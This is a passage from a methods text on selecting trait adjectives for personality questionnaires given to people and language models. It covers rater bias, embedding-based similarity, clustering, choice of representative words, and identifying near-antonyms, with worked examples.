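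Raters' expectations could make two unrelated traits look strongly correlated. Suppose that people's true talkativeness, T, and true sociability, S, are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Raters report T correctly, but for sociability they average what they have seen, S, with what they would expect from someone that talkative, T. Their sociability rating is then (S + T)/2. Its covariance with T and its variance are both 1/2, so the two ratings have a correlation of (1/2)/√(1/2), or about 0.71, even though the true correlation is zero.

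To test the hypothesis, Shweder and D'Andrade compared three measures of the same kinds of behaviour: how often the behaviours occurred together in records that observers made on the spot, how they correlated in ratings from memory, and how similar judges thought their descriptions were. The correlations in the ratings from memory were closer to the similarity judgements than to the records.

One reply is that the records can be wrong. If observers must file each act under a single heading, they can record a sarcastic remark as "critical" or as "hostile" but not as both. The records will then show less overlap than there was, and the raters may have remembered correctly. Another reply is that filling in from meaning isn't always a mistake. People may have come to treat "talkative" and "sociable" as similar because they kept meeting people who were both, in which case the guess about Anna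 is reasonable.

The most convincing reply is that raters agree with each other. Similarity in meaning can explain why people who call Anna talkative also call her sociable, but not why two people who have never discussed her both find her more talkative than Ben. This agreement has to come from something about Anna and Ben, if only their appearance or reputation. So the hypothesis gives good reason to doubt the exact size of correlations between words, but much less reason to doubt that ratings contain information about the people.

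The quiz about fictional characters avoids part of the problem, because volunteers in the version described above did not rate one character on several traits. They could still fill in answers from a shared stereotype. The problem is probably worse for language models. A model that rates itself in a fresh conversation usually has no record of its earlier ones, so much more of its answer could be filled in.

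Researchers can tolerate ratings that partly reflect the words' meanings if they only want to remove near-duplicates from a list, but such ratings are a serious problem if they want to say that two traits go together in people or in models.

### Similarity computed from text

If ratings partly reflect meaning, it may be possible to estimate them from text without asking people. Cutler and Condon did this with DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that can fill in blanks. They gave it a sentence describing a personality as "___ ___ and patient", and repeated this with each of the 435 words in place of "patient". Before the model predicts a word for a blank, it represents the blank as a list of 1,024 numbers. Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists to get the data for "patient". Adjectives that fit alongside similar words get similar numbers, so the researchers could correlate words across the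 1,024 numbers as they would across people.

They compared the resulting components with those from the survey using the congruence coefficient, which is 1 if the words have the same pattern of loadings on both. The coefficient was 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 for the first three components. Cutler and Condon count values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity, so only the first component meets their standard.

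Agreement on single pairs was lower. The model and survey correlations had the same sign for 75.1 percent of the 94,395 pairs. In most of the mismatches, the survey correlation was too close to zero for its sign to be reliable. Cutler and Condon conclude that about 96 percent of the reliable correlations agreed, but this seems too high. Mismatches with a reliable survey correlation made up 4.5 percent of all pairs, and fewer than half of all pairs had a reliable survey correlation (the median absolute correlation was 0.069, and about 0.086 is needed). Agreement among the reliable correlations must therefore be below 91 percent, which is still high.

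Some of the differences came from flaws in the survey data. Respondents' ratings placed "transparent" nearest to "animated", "gossipy" and "meek", perhaps because many of them were unsure of the word, while the model placed it near "candid" and "frank". The model also made mistakes, such as placing "weariless" next to "dull" and "lethargic", which mean nearly the opposite. Of the 18 models the researchers tried, the largest and newest general models came closest to the survey, and one trained on health records did badly.

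Cutler and Condon take the overall match between ratings and text as support for the lexical hypothesis, which they distinguish from the claim that raters only report their own ideas about words. But their result can't decide between the two, because ratings and text should have a similar structure whether language records real differences between people or raters base their ratings on what the words mean.

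Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, kept a target person. They showed a model a personal story, asked for one adjective to describe its author, and recorded the log probability of each of Goldberg's 100 markers as the answer. This produced a table with a row for each story and a column for each adjective. They subtracted each column's average, because common adjectives are more probable whatever the story, and applied singular value decomposition. The first five dimensions accounted for 74.3 percent of the variance, and the researchers could match each to a Big Five trait.

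This is much tidier than the 22.4 percent in the human ratings, but the design makes a tidy result likely. GPT-4 wrote the stories with instructions to express particular Big Five traits, so the Big Five were built in, as they were in Goldberg's markers. The study does show that models can recover traits from a text. Across nine models, the dimensions identified whether the author was meant to be high or low on a trait in 67 to 79 percent of cases on average. But the study is not good evidence that the same five dimensions would appear with ordinary stories or a different list.

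Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, trained a model on real survey answers. Their items were mostly full statements. They started from a model that measures how close two sentences are in meaning. That model handled opposites poorly, placing "I am the life of the party" about as close to "I keep in the background" (0.35) as to "I make friends easily" (0.32). They trained it first to give contradictory sentences negative values, and then to predict the correlations between items in existing surveys.

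They registered the model's predictions for a new set of items before collecting the answers. The final analysis covered 387 people and 246 items, which form 30,135 pairs. After adjustment for sampling error, the predicted correlations between items correlated at 0.59 with the actual ones, compared with 0.33 for the original model. The figure was 0.71 in a pilot study with items more like those in the training data.

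The model was still weak at predicting whether a correlation was positive or negative. It predicted that 67 percent of the correlations between items would be positive, but only 59 percent were. The sign was wrong for 19 percent of its positive predictions and 16 percent of its negative ones. Hommel and Arslan liken the predictions to the results of a small pilot study, which can suggest where to look but need to be confirmed with human data. Single adjectives give a model less text to work with than full statements do, so accuracy could differ for a word list.

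### Using one model's sense of words to test another

These methods take so little work that a researcher could use one model to build the whole adjective set and then use it to test another. But both models have probably learned from much the same text, which makes the test partly circular.

Suppose "curious", "playful" and "imaginative" form a group in model A's representations. A researcher puts all three on the list, and model B gives itself similar ratings on them. These ratings may not show that B has a single trait behind the three words. B may only have learned from text similar to A's that the words go together, and it would then give the same answers without having any such trait. This is the systematic distortion hypothesis applied to a model instead of a human rater.

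A second problem arises if A treats "thorough" and "verbose" as near-duplicates, because both apply to long answers, and the researcher keeps only "thorough". The list then can't distinguish a chatbot that covers everything from one that merely goes on too long. This problem is harder to notice because the ratings have no column for "verbose".

The risk depends on the use. Text is good evidence of meaning, so using it to find near-synonyms does little harm if a person checks the results. Predictions like those of Hommel and Arslan are also less circular, because the model was trained on people's answers. But Hommel and Arslan warn that language models' training data may have included published questionnaire items side by side. Some apparent agreement with human data could be recall, and this could also affect well-known word lists such as Goldberg's.

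A researcher can use a model to shorten a long list of candidate words and then have people rate and sort the words that remain. The words on which the model and the people disagree are the most useful for checking circularity. If model A treats two words as nearly the same but people often ascribe one without the other, model B's ratings of those words can show whether it follows the text or something closer to the human pattern.

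## Grouping the adjectives and choosing words from each group

A researcher with ratings or similarity judgements for 500 trait adjectives may want a final adjective set of about 60. The usual way to get there is to group the words that go together and keep one or two from each group. The procedure has five steps:

1. Turn the correlations or similarity judgements into distances between words.
2. Group the words that are close together.
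3. Decide how many groups to keep.
4. Choose words to represent each group.
5. Check that the chosen words still cover what the full list covered.

Earlier psychologists mostly grouped adjectives by their own sense of which words belonged together. Wood, Nye and Saucier (2010), in *Identification and measurement of a more comprehensive set of person-descriptive trait markers*, used an algorithm instead. They applied it to 700 American adults' self-ratings on 504 of the most common English adjectives for describing people, including words for looks and status that most lists leave out. They ended up with 61 groups.

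### Distances that separate or join opposites

The simplest distance between two words is 1 − r, where r is their correlation. This distance is 0 for words whose ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 1 for unrelated words and 2 for perfect opposites. Another option is 1 − |r|, which ignores the sign of the correlation.

Suppose that "talkative" and "quiet" correlate at −0.60. With a distance of 1 − r, they are 1.6 apart, so they go into separate groups. With a distance of 1 − |r|, they are only 0.4 apart and will probably share a bipolar group that runs from talkative to quiet.

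Using 1 − r as the distance between words suits a researcher who wants groups of near-synonyms, because each end of a dimension gets its own group and its own representative. Using 1 − |r| puts both ends in one group, which suits a researcher who wants each group to stand for a whole dimension, but the researcher then has to pick a word from each end to keep both in the list. It can also group two words that correlate negatively just because one is a compliment and the other an insult.

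Ignoring the sign can also produce muddled groups. Suppose "outspoken" correlates at 0.4 with both "honest" and "rude", while "honest" and "rude" correlate at −0.4. All three pairs are 0.6 apart by 1 − |r|, so the words could easily form one group. Reversing the ratings on "rude" would make them correlate positively with "honest" but negatively with "outspoken", so nobody could score the group sensibly.

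Wood and colleagues avoided this by adding a reversed copy of every word, which gave them 1,008 columns instead of 504. If "talkative" and "quiet" correlate at −0.60, then "talkative" and reversed "quiet" correlate at 0.60 and can join the same group. But no combination of original and reversed versions of "outspoken", "honest" and "rude" brings all three close together. The analysis produced every group twice, once in each direction, so the researchers discarded one set.

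In their results, "talkative" and "quiet" unexpectedly fell into different groups. Reversed "talkative" joined "bashful" and "shy", while reversed "quiet" joined "loud" and "noisy". Respondents apparently took "talkative" to be about ease with people and "quiet" to be about volume.

### Hierarchical clustering and k-means

Hierarchical clustering starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Suppose "kind" and "caring" are 0.3 apart, "bold" and "daring" 0.4, "kind" and "polite" 0.5, "caring" and "polite" 0.7, and all other pairs 1.0. The algorithm first merges "kind" with "caring", then "bold" with "daring".

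The next merge depends on how the researcher measures the distance from "polite" to the group of "kind" and "caring". Average linkage uses the mean of the distances from "polite" to each word, which is 0.6, while complete linkage uses the larger distance, 0.7. If the researcher stops merging at 0.65, average linkage gives two groups and complete linkage gives three, with "polite" still on its own.

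The number of groups Wood and colleagues found depended considerably on the linkage method. They stopped merging at roughly the point where correlations fell below 0.30, and counted only groups of at least three words. Average linkage gave 55 groups, complete linkage gave 81, and a third method, which keeps the average distance within each merged group small, gave 62. They then kept groups that largely recurred across the methods. In a group of three, every pair of words also had to correlate at more than 0.30, and the average correlation had to be more than 0.40. The rule for larger groups was slightly looser. This left 62 groups containing 302 of the 504 words. After splitting one group and merging some that overlapped, they had 61.

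The three-word minimum excluded 23 pairs, including "careful" and "cautious", "efficient" and "thorough", and "trusting" and "suspicious". Anyone studying chatbots would probably want all three pairs, even if a trait with only two common words may not matter much when people describe their friends.

K-means works differently and needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It treats each word as a point, with one coordinate for each respondent's rating. The steps are:

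1. Place k provisional centres among the points.
2. Assign each word to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its words.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no word changes group.

K-means can produce different groups from different starting centres, so researchers usually run it many times and keep the tightest result. If the ratings are standardized, the squared distance between two words is proportional to 1 − r, where r is their correlation, so opposites go into separate groups unless the researcher adds reversed copies. K-means also assigns every word to a group, even one that is close to no other, while hierarchical clustering can leave such a word on its own.

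### Why not use factor analysis?

Both kinds of clustering put each word in exactly one group, but many trait words belong in more than one. In the data of Wood and colleagues, for example, "confident" and "self-assured" together correlated at 0.45 with both a measure of extraversion and a measure of emotional stability. Factor analysis can represent this overlap because a word can load on several factors.

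Clustering is better than factor analysis for shortening a list because it is designed to find narrow groups of interchangeable words. Factor analysis is designed to find a few broad dimensions, and words on the same dimension may differ in important ways. When Wood and colleagues tested 507 students, women and men scored almost the same on extraversion (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations), but women rated themselves higher on "enthusiastic, excited" (by 0.33) and lower on "bold, assertive" (by 0.20). Two chatbots could also have equal extraversion scores even if one is enthusiastic and the other is pushy, so a list needs words for both traits.

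### Setting the number of groups

A common guide to the number of groups is the silhouette, which compares a word's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. If a is the word's mean distance to the other words in its group, and b is its mean distance to the words in the nearest other group, its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The value is close to 1 for a word well inside its group and negative for a word closer to another group. In the example above, with "kind", "caring" and "polite" in one group and "bold" and "daring" in the other, "polite" has a = 0.6 and b = 1.0, so its silhouette is 0.4. The average over all five words is 0.54. If "polite" has its own group, the average falls to 0.43 (a word on its own counts as 0), so two groups score better than three.

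Silhouette scores are higher for clearly separated groups, which aren't always the most useful groups for building a list. Trait words often separate most clearly into compliments and insults, so a researcher who relied on the silhouette alone might end up with just those two groups.

Resampling tests whether the groups depend on who happened to take part. The researcher draws a new set of respondents at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and clusters the words again. Over a hundred rounds, two words that share a group 95 times are dependably grouped, unlike two that share one only 50 times. The number of groups is good if most pairs are nearly always together or nearly always apart.

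A second sample is a harder test, because the respondents may differ in age, education or how well they know the words. Wood and colleagues collected three more samples, but those participants rated only the finished items, so their ratings can't show whether the same 61 groups would form again.

### Combining ratings with similarity judgements

A researcher who has both human trait ratings and similarity judgements needs a rule for combining them. One option is a weighted sum. The researcher standardizes both sets of distances, so that 0 means an average distance and negative values mean closer than average, and then adds them:

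combined distance = w × (distance in ratings) + (1 − w) × (distance in judgements)

The sum doesn't show whether two words are close because of the ratings or the judgements. Suppose "bookish" and "shy" have a distance of −2 in the ratings and 0 in the judgements, while "thrifty" and "stingy" have 0 in the ratings and −2 in the judgements. With equal weights, both pairs get −1. The weight w is also arbitrary, so it makes sense to try several values and see which groups change.

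The other option is to cluster the two sets of distances separately and keep only groups that appear in both. "Bookish" and "shy" then stay apart, as do "thrifty" and "stingy". The remaining groups are well supported, but many words won't belong to any of them. If the researcher drops those words, the list loses whole traits. Keeping them as groups of one makes the list longer, but is probably the better choice for language models, since it adds only a few questions for each redundant word, and the researcher can't recover a missing word after the study.

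In either case, both sets of distances should treat opposites the same way. Judges who sort words by similarity mostly put opposites in different piles, so the distance for the ratings should be 1 − r, which also places opposites far apart.

### Choosing the words

A simple rule for choosing a representative is to take the word with the smallest mean distance to the rest of its group. Among "kind", "caring" and "polite", the mean distances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the rule selects "kind". A few restrictions make the rule safer:

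- **Familiarity.** The most central word may be an obscure one, so the familiarity screen has to come first.
- **Different roots.** "Skilled" and "skillful" add little to each other. A respondent can also give them matching ratings because they look alike, which makes the ratings seem more reliable than they are.
- **Equal numbers.** The groups of Wood and colleagues had between three and nine words. Nine were about humour ("funny", "witty", "hilarious" and so on) and only three about generosity. A list that kept them all would give humour three times the weight.

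Wood and colleagues fitted a single factor to each group and generally took the two words with the highest loadings. They made exceptions to avoid negated words, preferring "clumsy" to "ungraceful", and to favour words for behaviour over words for reputation, preferring "influential" to "well-known". They wanted close synonyms because they would combine each pair into a single item, such as "outgoing, sociable", to make the item's meaning clearer.

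Those items were fairly reliable for their length. When students answered 54 of them twice within about a week, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.46 to 0.90. Scales that averaged five items reached 0.71 to 0.84. One item per group is therefore enough for a broad survey of traits, but a study that depends on one particular trait needs more items for that trait.

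Taking equal numbers of words from each group covers the Big Five unevenly. Of the 61 items, 28 correlated at more than 0.30 with agreeableness and only three with openness, because English has many more common words for being nice or nasty than for being open-minded. A researcher who wants to compare models on openness has to add words for it.

To check coverage, Wood and colleagues compared the factors in their shortened list with those that Saucier had found in all 504 words. In the seven-factor solutions, both lists had five factors that resembled the Big Five and one for physical attractiveness. In the full list, the seventh factor consisted of very negative traits that few people claim, while in the short list it was about being traditional. Both analyses used the same respondents, so the comparison tests only whether shortening the list changed its content.

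However, the loss of a single narrow trait may not show up in the factors. A more direct check is to find each dropped word's strongest correlation with any remaining word. If that correlation is low, the list has no close substitute for the dropped word, and the researcher can put it back if it matters.

### Clustering 2,818 adjectives by meaning

Since these steps need only distances or coordinates, researchers can also apply them to embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, did this for the 2,818 adjectives that Condon and colleagues had published. They used an embedding model tuned on text about personality, which represented each word as 768 numbers, and divided the words into six groups with k-means. They explain the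 choice of six inconsistently. In the methods section they say that silhouettes for two to ten groups supported it, but in the results section they mention trial and error.

They measured how tight each group was by its cohesion, the average cosine similarity between its words and its centre. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The tightest group, with a cohesion of 0.70, was about personal inadequacy. Its most typical words were "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable".

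All five words begin with a negative prefix, and Bouguettaya and Stuart say that the cohesion of the groups was closely tied to the form of the words. These words may therefore have grouped together as much because of "un-" and "in-" as because of any shared idea of inadequacy. A researcher who first removed negated words, or at least avoided them as Wood and colleagues did, might have found that a different group was the tightest.

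Bouguettaya and Stuart also tested whether the six groups could describe differences between communities on the discussion site Reddit, using up to a million comments. In most communities, more than 83 percent of the trait adjectives came from a single group of negative words. When they sorted the adjectives by the Big Five instead, they found interpretable differences. The ADHD forum, for example, had the largest share of words related to conscientiousness, at 15.5 percent.

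The researchers conclude that the Big Five describe the communities far better, and for this purpose that seems right. But the comparison favoured the Big Five, because the researchers defined each of those traits with adjectives that psychologists had already selected to mark it. On another test, of how close 300 questionnaire statements were to the nearest group or trait, the scores were almost equal (0.312 for the Big Five and 0.308 for the six groups). The study is also of little help in choosing words for a list. The six groups divide 2,818 words, an average of about 470 each, and no single word can represent so many.

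Another problem with general-purpose embeddings is that they reflect how people write about everything, including products and money. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) clustered the 100 words nearest to each end of the Big Five in an embedding space. The words nearest to high conscientiousness formed one group about quality assurance ("ensure", "deliver") and another about good products ("durable", "sleek", "sturdy"). Those nearest to low neuroticism were about budgeting and luxury. Starting from a screened list of trait adjectives removes most of these words, but "robust" could still end up near "durable" when the researcher wants a word about people.

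### Adding participants' answers to the embeddings

If embeddings alone give poor groups, human answers might improve them. Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2025, *Embedded Personalities*) clustered the embeddings of 100 adjectives in an earlier pilot, and the silhouette score was highest for five groups, which closely matched the Big Five. This result was unsurprising because they had chosen 20 adjectives for each Big Five trait, half from a previous study and half by asking ChatGPT-4o for Big Five adjectives.

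Müller (2026), in *Semantic Factor Analysis*, added data from 55 participants, who answered 50 questionnaire statements, one for each adjective, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the average answer to the statement for "anxious" was 3.2, Müller multiplied all 300 numbers in the embedding of "anxious" by 3.2. He then reduced the 300 dimensions to five with principal component analysis and formed five groups with k-means.

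He judged the groups by their purity, the share of words in a group that belong to the same Big Five trait. Average purity was 62.5 percent with the weights and 52.0 percent without them, an improvement of roughly five words in a set of only 50.

The weights leave out the most useful part of the participants' answers, which is whether the people who agreed with one statement also agreed with another. They depend only on how strongly people agreed with each statement on average, so two adjectives with an average of 3.2 get the same weight whether their answers correlate at 0.6 or at −0.6. People also tend to agree more with flattering statements, so the weights may partly reflect how flattering each statement is. Müller compared the weighted embeddings only with unweighted ones. Shuffling the 50 weights among the words and repeating the analysis would show whether the participants' answers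 contributed to the improvement.

The unweighted groups were also better separated. Their average silhouette was 0.476, whereas the best weighted solution scored 0.0433, so its groups were barely separate. That solution had four groups, although the paper says elsewhere that five was best for both versions.

Müller presents the method as an option for small samples, because a conventional factor analysis of the same 55 people fitted very badly. With 55 respondents, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.13, so information from text could help. But the weighted sum of distances described above would use the correlations themselves, and the researcher could give them more weight as the sample grew.

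### Are groups from ratings better than groups from text?

Wood and colleagues obtained narrow, usable groups from ratings, while Bouguettaya and Stuart obtained broad, partly evaluative ones from text. This doesn't show that only ratings work, because the studies also differed in other ways that could each explain part of the difference. They differed in the number of groups (61 against six), in how they treated opposites, and in whether a word could stay out of every group. One also started from a list of common words, while the other's list included many rare ones.

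Some independent evidence suggests that grouping adjectives by ratings and grouping them by meaning produce different groups. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) measured how similar in meaning the leading words are within each factor of HEXACO, a six-factor model of personality derived from human ratings. The average similarity was 0.50, compared with 0.36 for adjectives picked at random. Words grouped by ratings are therefore only somewhat closer in meaning than random ones, so an algorithm that uses only meaning will probably miss many of these groups.

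A fairer comparison would apply the same procedure to human ratings and embeddings of the same words. The 435 adjectives that Cutler and Condon analysed would be suitable, because both kinds of data already exist for them.

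## Finding pairs of near-antonyms

A list of 60 well-chosen adjectives can include "bold" but no word for the opposite kind of conduct. A low rating on "bold" is then hard to interpret, because the respondent may be timid, cautious or just ordinary. Including near-antonyms, words for roughly opposite conduct on the same dimension, covers both ends. If the list also has "cautious", researchers can distinguish a respondent with low ratings on both words from one with a low rating on "bold" and a high rating on "cautious".

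Researchers can use pairs of near-antonyms to detect acquiescence and to test whether a respondent's ratings are coherent. Bipolar items depend on good pairs even more, because the two words share one scale. If a researcher puts "brave" at one end and "careful" at the other, a respondent who is both has to choose the middle, and so does one who is neither.

*More than just noise* explains that opposed items in human surveys help control acquiescence but are harder to read and more sensitive to careless answers. It cites simulations in which 10 percent of respondents answered the reversed items carelessly. That was enough for factor analyses to reject the correct single-trait model and find a spurious extra factor.

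### Three kinds of opposition

Two questions are enough to classify a pair: whether one person can fit both words, and whether one person can fit neither.

| Kind | Example | Can both fit? | Can neither fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictories | honest, dishonest | no | no |
| Contraries | generous, stingy | no | yes |
| Loose contrasts | brave, careful | yes | yes |

Most near-antonyms are contraries, meaning that a person can't be both but can be neither. For example, someone who gives an ordinary amount is neither generous nor stingy. "Honest" and "dishonest" are about as close as trait words get to contradictories, where exactly one word must apply, though someone who tells an occasional lie may not fit either very well. Loosely contrasting words such as "brave" and "careful" make poor pairs because the same person can be both, as a good firefighter is.

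Even perfect contraries can have a weak correlation. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 are generous, 10 are stingy and 60 are neither. Nobody is both, yet the correlation between the two words is only about −0.22. If the 70 people who aren't generous were all stingy, it would be −1.

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave participants on several online platforms 27 pairs of statements that were meant to contradict each other. "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert" correlated at −0.85 and −0.75 in two samples of 100 people. "I have many pets" and "I have few pets" correlated at only −0.15 and −0.05, perhaps because people with no pets disagreed with both. "I like to play it safe" and "Danger excites me" correlated at −0.31 and −0.37. Kay points out that a person could play it safe and still find danger exciting, so these two statements may be only loosely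 opposed.

### Why exact opposites usually need a prefix

People mostly coin trait words for conduct that stands out, so the ordinary conduct between two extremes has no name. A word can also have several opposites. "Generous" contrasts with "stingy" in how a person spends money, with "selfish" in how much they care about others, and with "greedy" in how much they take. None of these is the exact opposite, because each means something more than "not generous". A negating prefix avoids this problem because "ungenerous" just means "not generous".

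Negative prefixes mostly attach to favourable words, though there are exceptions such as "unselfish". *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (Hénot-Mortier, 2024) gives "incompetent", "immodest" and "dishonest" as examples, and notes that English has no word "disarrogant". Most prefixed pairs contrast a compliment with an insult, so researchers can't use them to tell self-praise from a real disposition.

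Many prefixed words are also rare. In Hénot-Mortier's set of 107 adjective pairs, eight of the ten least frequent words had a negating prefix, including "uncommunicative" and "unambitious". A hurried reader can also miss a prefix like "un-" and then seem to contradict themselves. Kay reworded several statements to remove words like "don't" for the same reason.

Near-antonyms that share a root are a weak test of coherence, for the same reason that "skilled" and "skillful" add little to each other. "Messy" is a better partner for "organized" than "disorganized" is, although its meaning is slightly different. Prefixed opposites still make sense when both words are common and no good alternative exists, as with "patient" and "impatient".

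### Dictionaries and WordNet

The easiest way to find opposites is to look up each adjective. A program can do this with WordNet, a lexical database of English from Princeton University. Its entries separate the senses of a word and list antonyms for some of them. They also link many adjectives to a more central word with a similar meaning, so a program can find indirect opposites by going, for example, from "swift" to "fast" and then to "slow".

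The input is a list of words, and the output is possible opposites for each sense of each word. Gaps are common because many trait words have no conventional antonym. Picking the wrong sense is also a typical error, since the opposite of "cold" is "hot" for the weather but "warm" for a person. Dictionaries also list many prefixed words because these are the safest antonyms to include.

### Asking people which words are opposites

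Researchers can ask judges to name the opposite of each adjective, or to rate how opposite the words in given pairs are. Naming is quicker, since 100 adjectives need only 100 questions, but rating gives a score for every pair. With either method, researchers can then ask whether a person could be described by both words, or by neither.

The question put to judges has to be about opposition, because opposites are closely related in meaning. Glass, Holyoak and Kiger (1979), in *Role of Antonymy Relations in Semantic Judgments*, compared direct antonyms, such as "boy" and "girl", with indirect ones, such as "boy" and "sister". Raters considered the direct antonyms more closely related in meaning, yet people were faster to reject false sentences that contained them. Judges asked how related "generous" and "stingy" are may therefore give the pair a high score, even though they can see at once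 that the words conflict.

The advantage for direct antonyms was smaller when people only had to decide whether strings of letters were words. Some advantage remained, which suggests that familiar opposites come to mind together even when people aren't asked about meaning. Judges may therefore name a conventional opposite when a less familiar one describes the behavior better. They may also treat any compliment and any insult as opposites.

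A researcher can also misjudge which items are opposites. Kay originally included "I seldom feel blue" and "I am generally a happy person" as opposites, but dropped them because they mean much the same thing and correlated at 0.48. Having several judges makes such mistakes less likely.

### Ranking pairs by their raw correlation

A researcher who already has human trait ratings can look for near-antonyms without judging what the words mean, by calculating the raw correlation between every pair of adjectives and sorting the pairs from most negative to most positive. The typical error is to find pairs such as "kind" and "lazy", which may correlate negatively only because one word is praise and the other is criticism.

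Careless raters can also ruin the ranking. Kay gave the 27 pairs to 400 people on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and 26 of the pairs correlated positively. Kay explains that careless participants often give the same or nearly the same answer to many items in a row, which makes the items correlate positively regardless of what they mean. Even after Kay excluded the 47 percent of participants who failed an attention check, 18 pairs had reliably positive correlations, so a ranking based on the remaining answers would have missed most of the opposites.

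Even careful people don't answer the same way twice, which weakens correlations between items. The standard adjustment divides the correlation between two items by the square root of the product of their retest correlations. If two adjectives correlate at −0.45 and each has a retest correlation of 0.62, the adjusted value is −0.45/0.62, or about −0.73. *Using Retest-Adjusted Correlations as Indicators of the Semantic Similarity of Items* reports that adjusted correlations were better than raw ones at predicting whether judges would say two items meant the same thing. The study was about similar meanings, but the adjustment should help with opposites for the same reason.

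### Word embeddings

Language models learn their embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites often occur in the same contexts. Both "patient" and "rude" fit in "She is always ___ with customers", so training a model to predict words tends to give the two similar embeddings. A search for the words closest to "patient" therefore returns both synonyms and opposites, and the typical error is to mistake one for the other. The sentence model that Hommel and Arslan started from had this problem until they trained it on contradictory sentences.

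Researchers can narrow the search by combining embeddings with human ratings. Two words that are close in the embeddings may well be opposites if their ratings correlate negatively, and are more likely to be synonyms if their ratings correlate positively. Embeddings also help to exclude pairs such as "kind" and "lazy", which would probably be further apart. Human judges still have to check the candidates.

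### Asking a language model for opposites

Researchers can use a language model to generate several opposites for each adjective in a few minutes, along with explanations of how they differ. The results depend heavily on the prompt. If a researcher asks only for "the opposite of generous", the output may well be "ungenerous" or a conventional dictionary antonym. It is better to specify that the word describes a person's character, rule out words with the same root, and request one flattering and one unflattering opposite. For "cautious", this could produce "bold" and "reckless".

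The typical error is a plausible pair that the model gives in only one direction. For example, it may give "generous" as the opposite of "greedy" but "stingy" as the opposite of "generous". The researcher should ask for each word's opposite in a separate conversation.

If the model has to choose among listed opposites, their order may also affect its choice. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed the answer options in a Big Five questionnaire and found only moderate agreement between the models' two sets of self-ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.401, where 1 is perfect agreement). Choosing antonyms is a different task, but shuffling the options and asking again is an easy way to check for an order effect.

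### A rule for choosing pairs

These methods make different mistakes, so a researcher can use all of them to collect candidates and then keep only the pairs that meet three conditions:

1. Most judges agree that the words describe opposite conduct.
2. Each word is the other's strongest opposite on the candidate list.
3. The words correlate negatively in human trait ratings.

Suppose that judges rate how opposite two words are from 0 to 10, and the results include these pairs:

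| Pair | Oppositeness | Each other's strongest opposite? | Correlation | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| generous, stingy | 9 | yes | −0.30 | yes |
| trusting, suspicious | 9 | yes | −0.35 | yes |
| generous, greedy | 7 | no | −0.25 | no |
| brave, careful | 4 | no | 0.05 | no |
| kind, lazy | 1 | no | −0.30 | no |

"Kind" and "lazy" have the same correlation as "generous" and "stingy", but the judges don't consider "kind" and "lazy" opposites. "Greedy" isn't paired with "generous" because "generous" already has a stronger opposite. "Greedy" can stay in the adjective set as a single word, since the rule only decides which words form pairs.

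The second condition depends on which words are on the list, so it is best to look for pairs before shortening it. If a screen had removed "stingy", then "generous" and "greedy" might have become a pair. Wood and colleagues' three-word minimum, for example, excluded "trusting" and "suspicious".

For the third condition, the correlation only has to be reliably below zero. With 500 raters, that means about −0.09 or lower. A stricter limit would exclude many contraries, such as "generous" and "stingy" in the example above, which had a correlation of only −0.22 even though nobody was both.

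Pairs of compliments, such as "bold" and "cautious", can still fail the condition even when they are opposites. In *The Multifaceted Self Effect*, Locke and Horowitz (1997) had people describe themselves and others on trait pairs that covered the full range of desirability. For desirable traits, they confirmed earlier findings that people ascribe more traits to themselves than to others. If some people do this more than others, they rate themselves higher on both compliments, which can hide a real opposition. A researcher should therefore calculate the pair's residual correlation, which leaves out the evaluative part of the ratings, before discarding it.

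### What predicts whether people answer consistently

Goldberg and Kilkowski (1985), in *The prediction of semantic consistency in self-descriptions*, tested how consistently people rate synonyms and antonyms. Respondents described themselves on 191 alphabetically ordered trait adjectives, which included sets of synonyms and antonyms. Half of each type were more difficult than the rest. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to see the adjectives either alone or with dictionary definitions. All respondents also completed a battery of demographic, cognitive and personality measures.

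People who saw the definitions answered more consistently, especially for the difficult antonyms. Some apparent contradictions must therefore have come from people not knowing a word or having another meaning in mind. But the definitions did not narrow the differences in consistency between pairs, which remained large.

Goldberg and Kilkowski could predict very well which people would answer consistently, but predicting which pairs would get consistent answers was as hard as it had been in earlier studies. So a researcher has to test a pair on people before relying on it, even if the words look like clear opposites.

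Definitions are easy to add to a language model's prompt, but the human ratings should then come from people who saw the same definitions, because definitions change how people answer.

### Psychometric antonyms and careless respondents

Curran (2016), in *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, distinguishes semantic antonyms, which researchers choose by meaning, from psychometric antonyms, which they find by looking for strong negative correlations in the data. "Happy" and "sad" are semantic antonyms, and they are also psychometric antonyms if people's ratings on them have a strong enough negative correlation.

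Researchers use psychometric antonyms to find people who answer without reading. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of questionnaire items, describes the procedure on its website. The researcher first selects the pairs of words whose answers correlate most negatively across the whole sample. Then, for each respondent, the researcher correlates the answers to one word of each pair with the answers to the other, entering every pair in both orders.

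Entering each pair in both orders matters because the choice of which word comes first is arbitrary. Suppose a respondent rates "talkative", "tidy" and "bold" 6, and "quiet", "messy" and "timid" 2. If the favourable word always comes first, the list of ratings for the first words is 6, 6, 6 and the list for the second words is 2, 2, 2. Neither list varies, so the correlation is undefined. With both orders, the lists are 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, and the correlation is −1. A respondent who rates both words of the first pair 6, both of the second 5 and both of the third 6 gets a correlation of 1 and looks careless.

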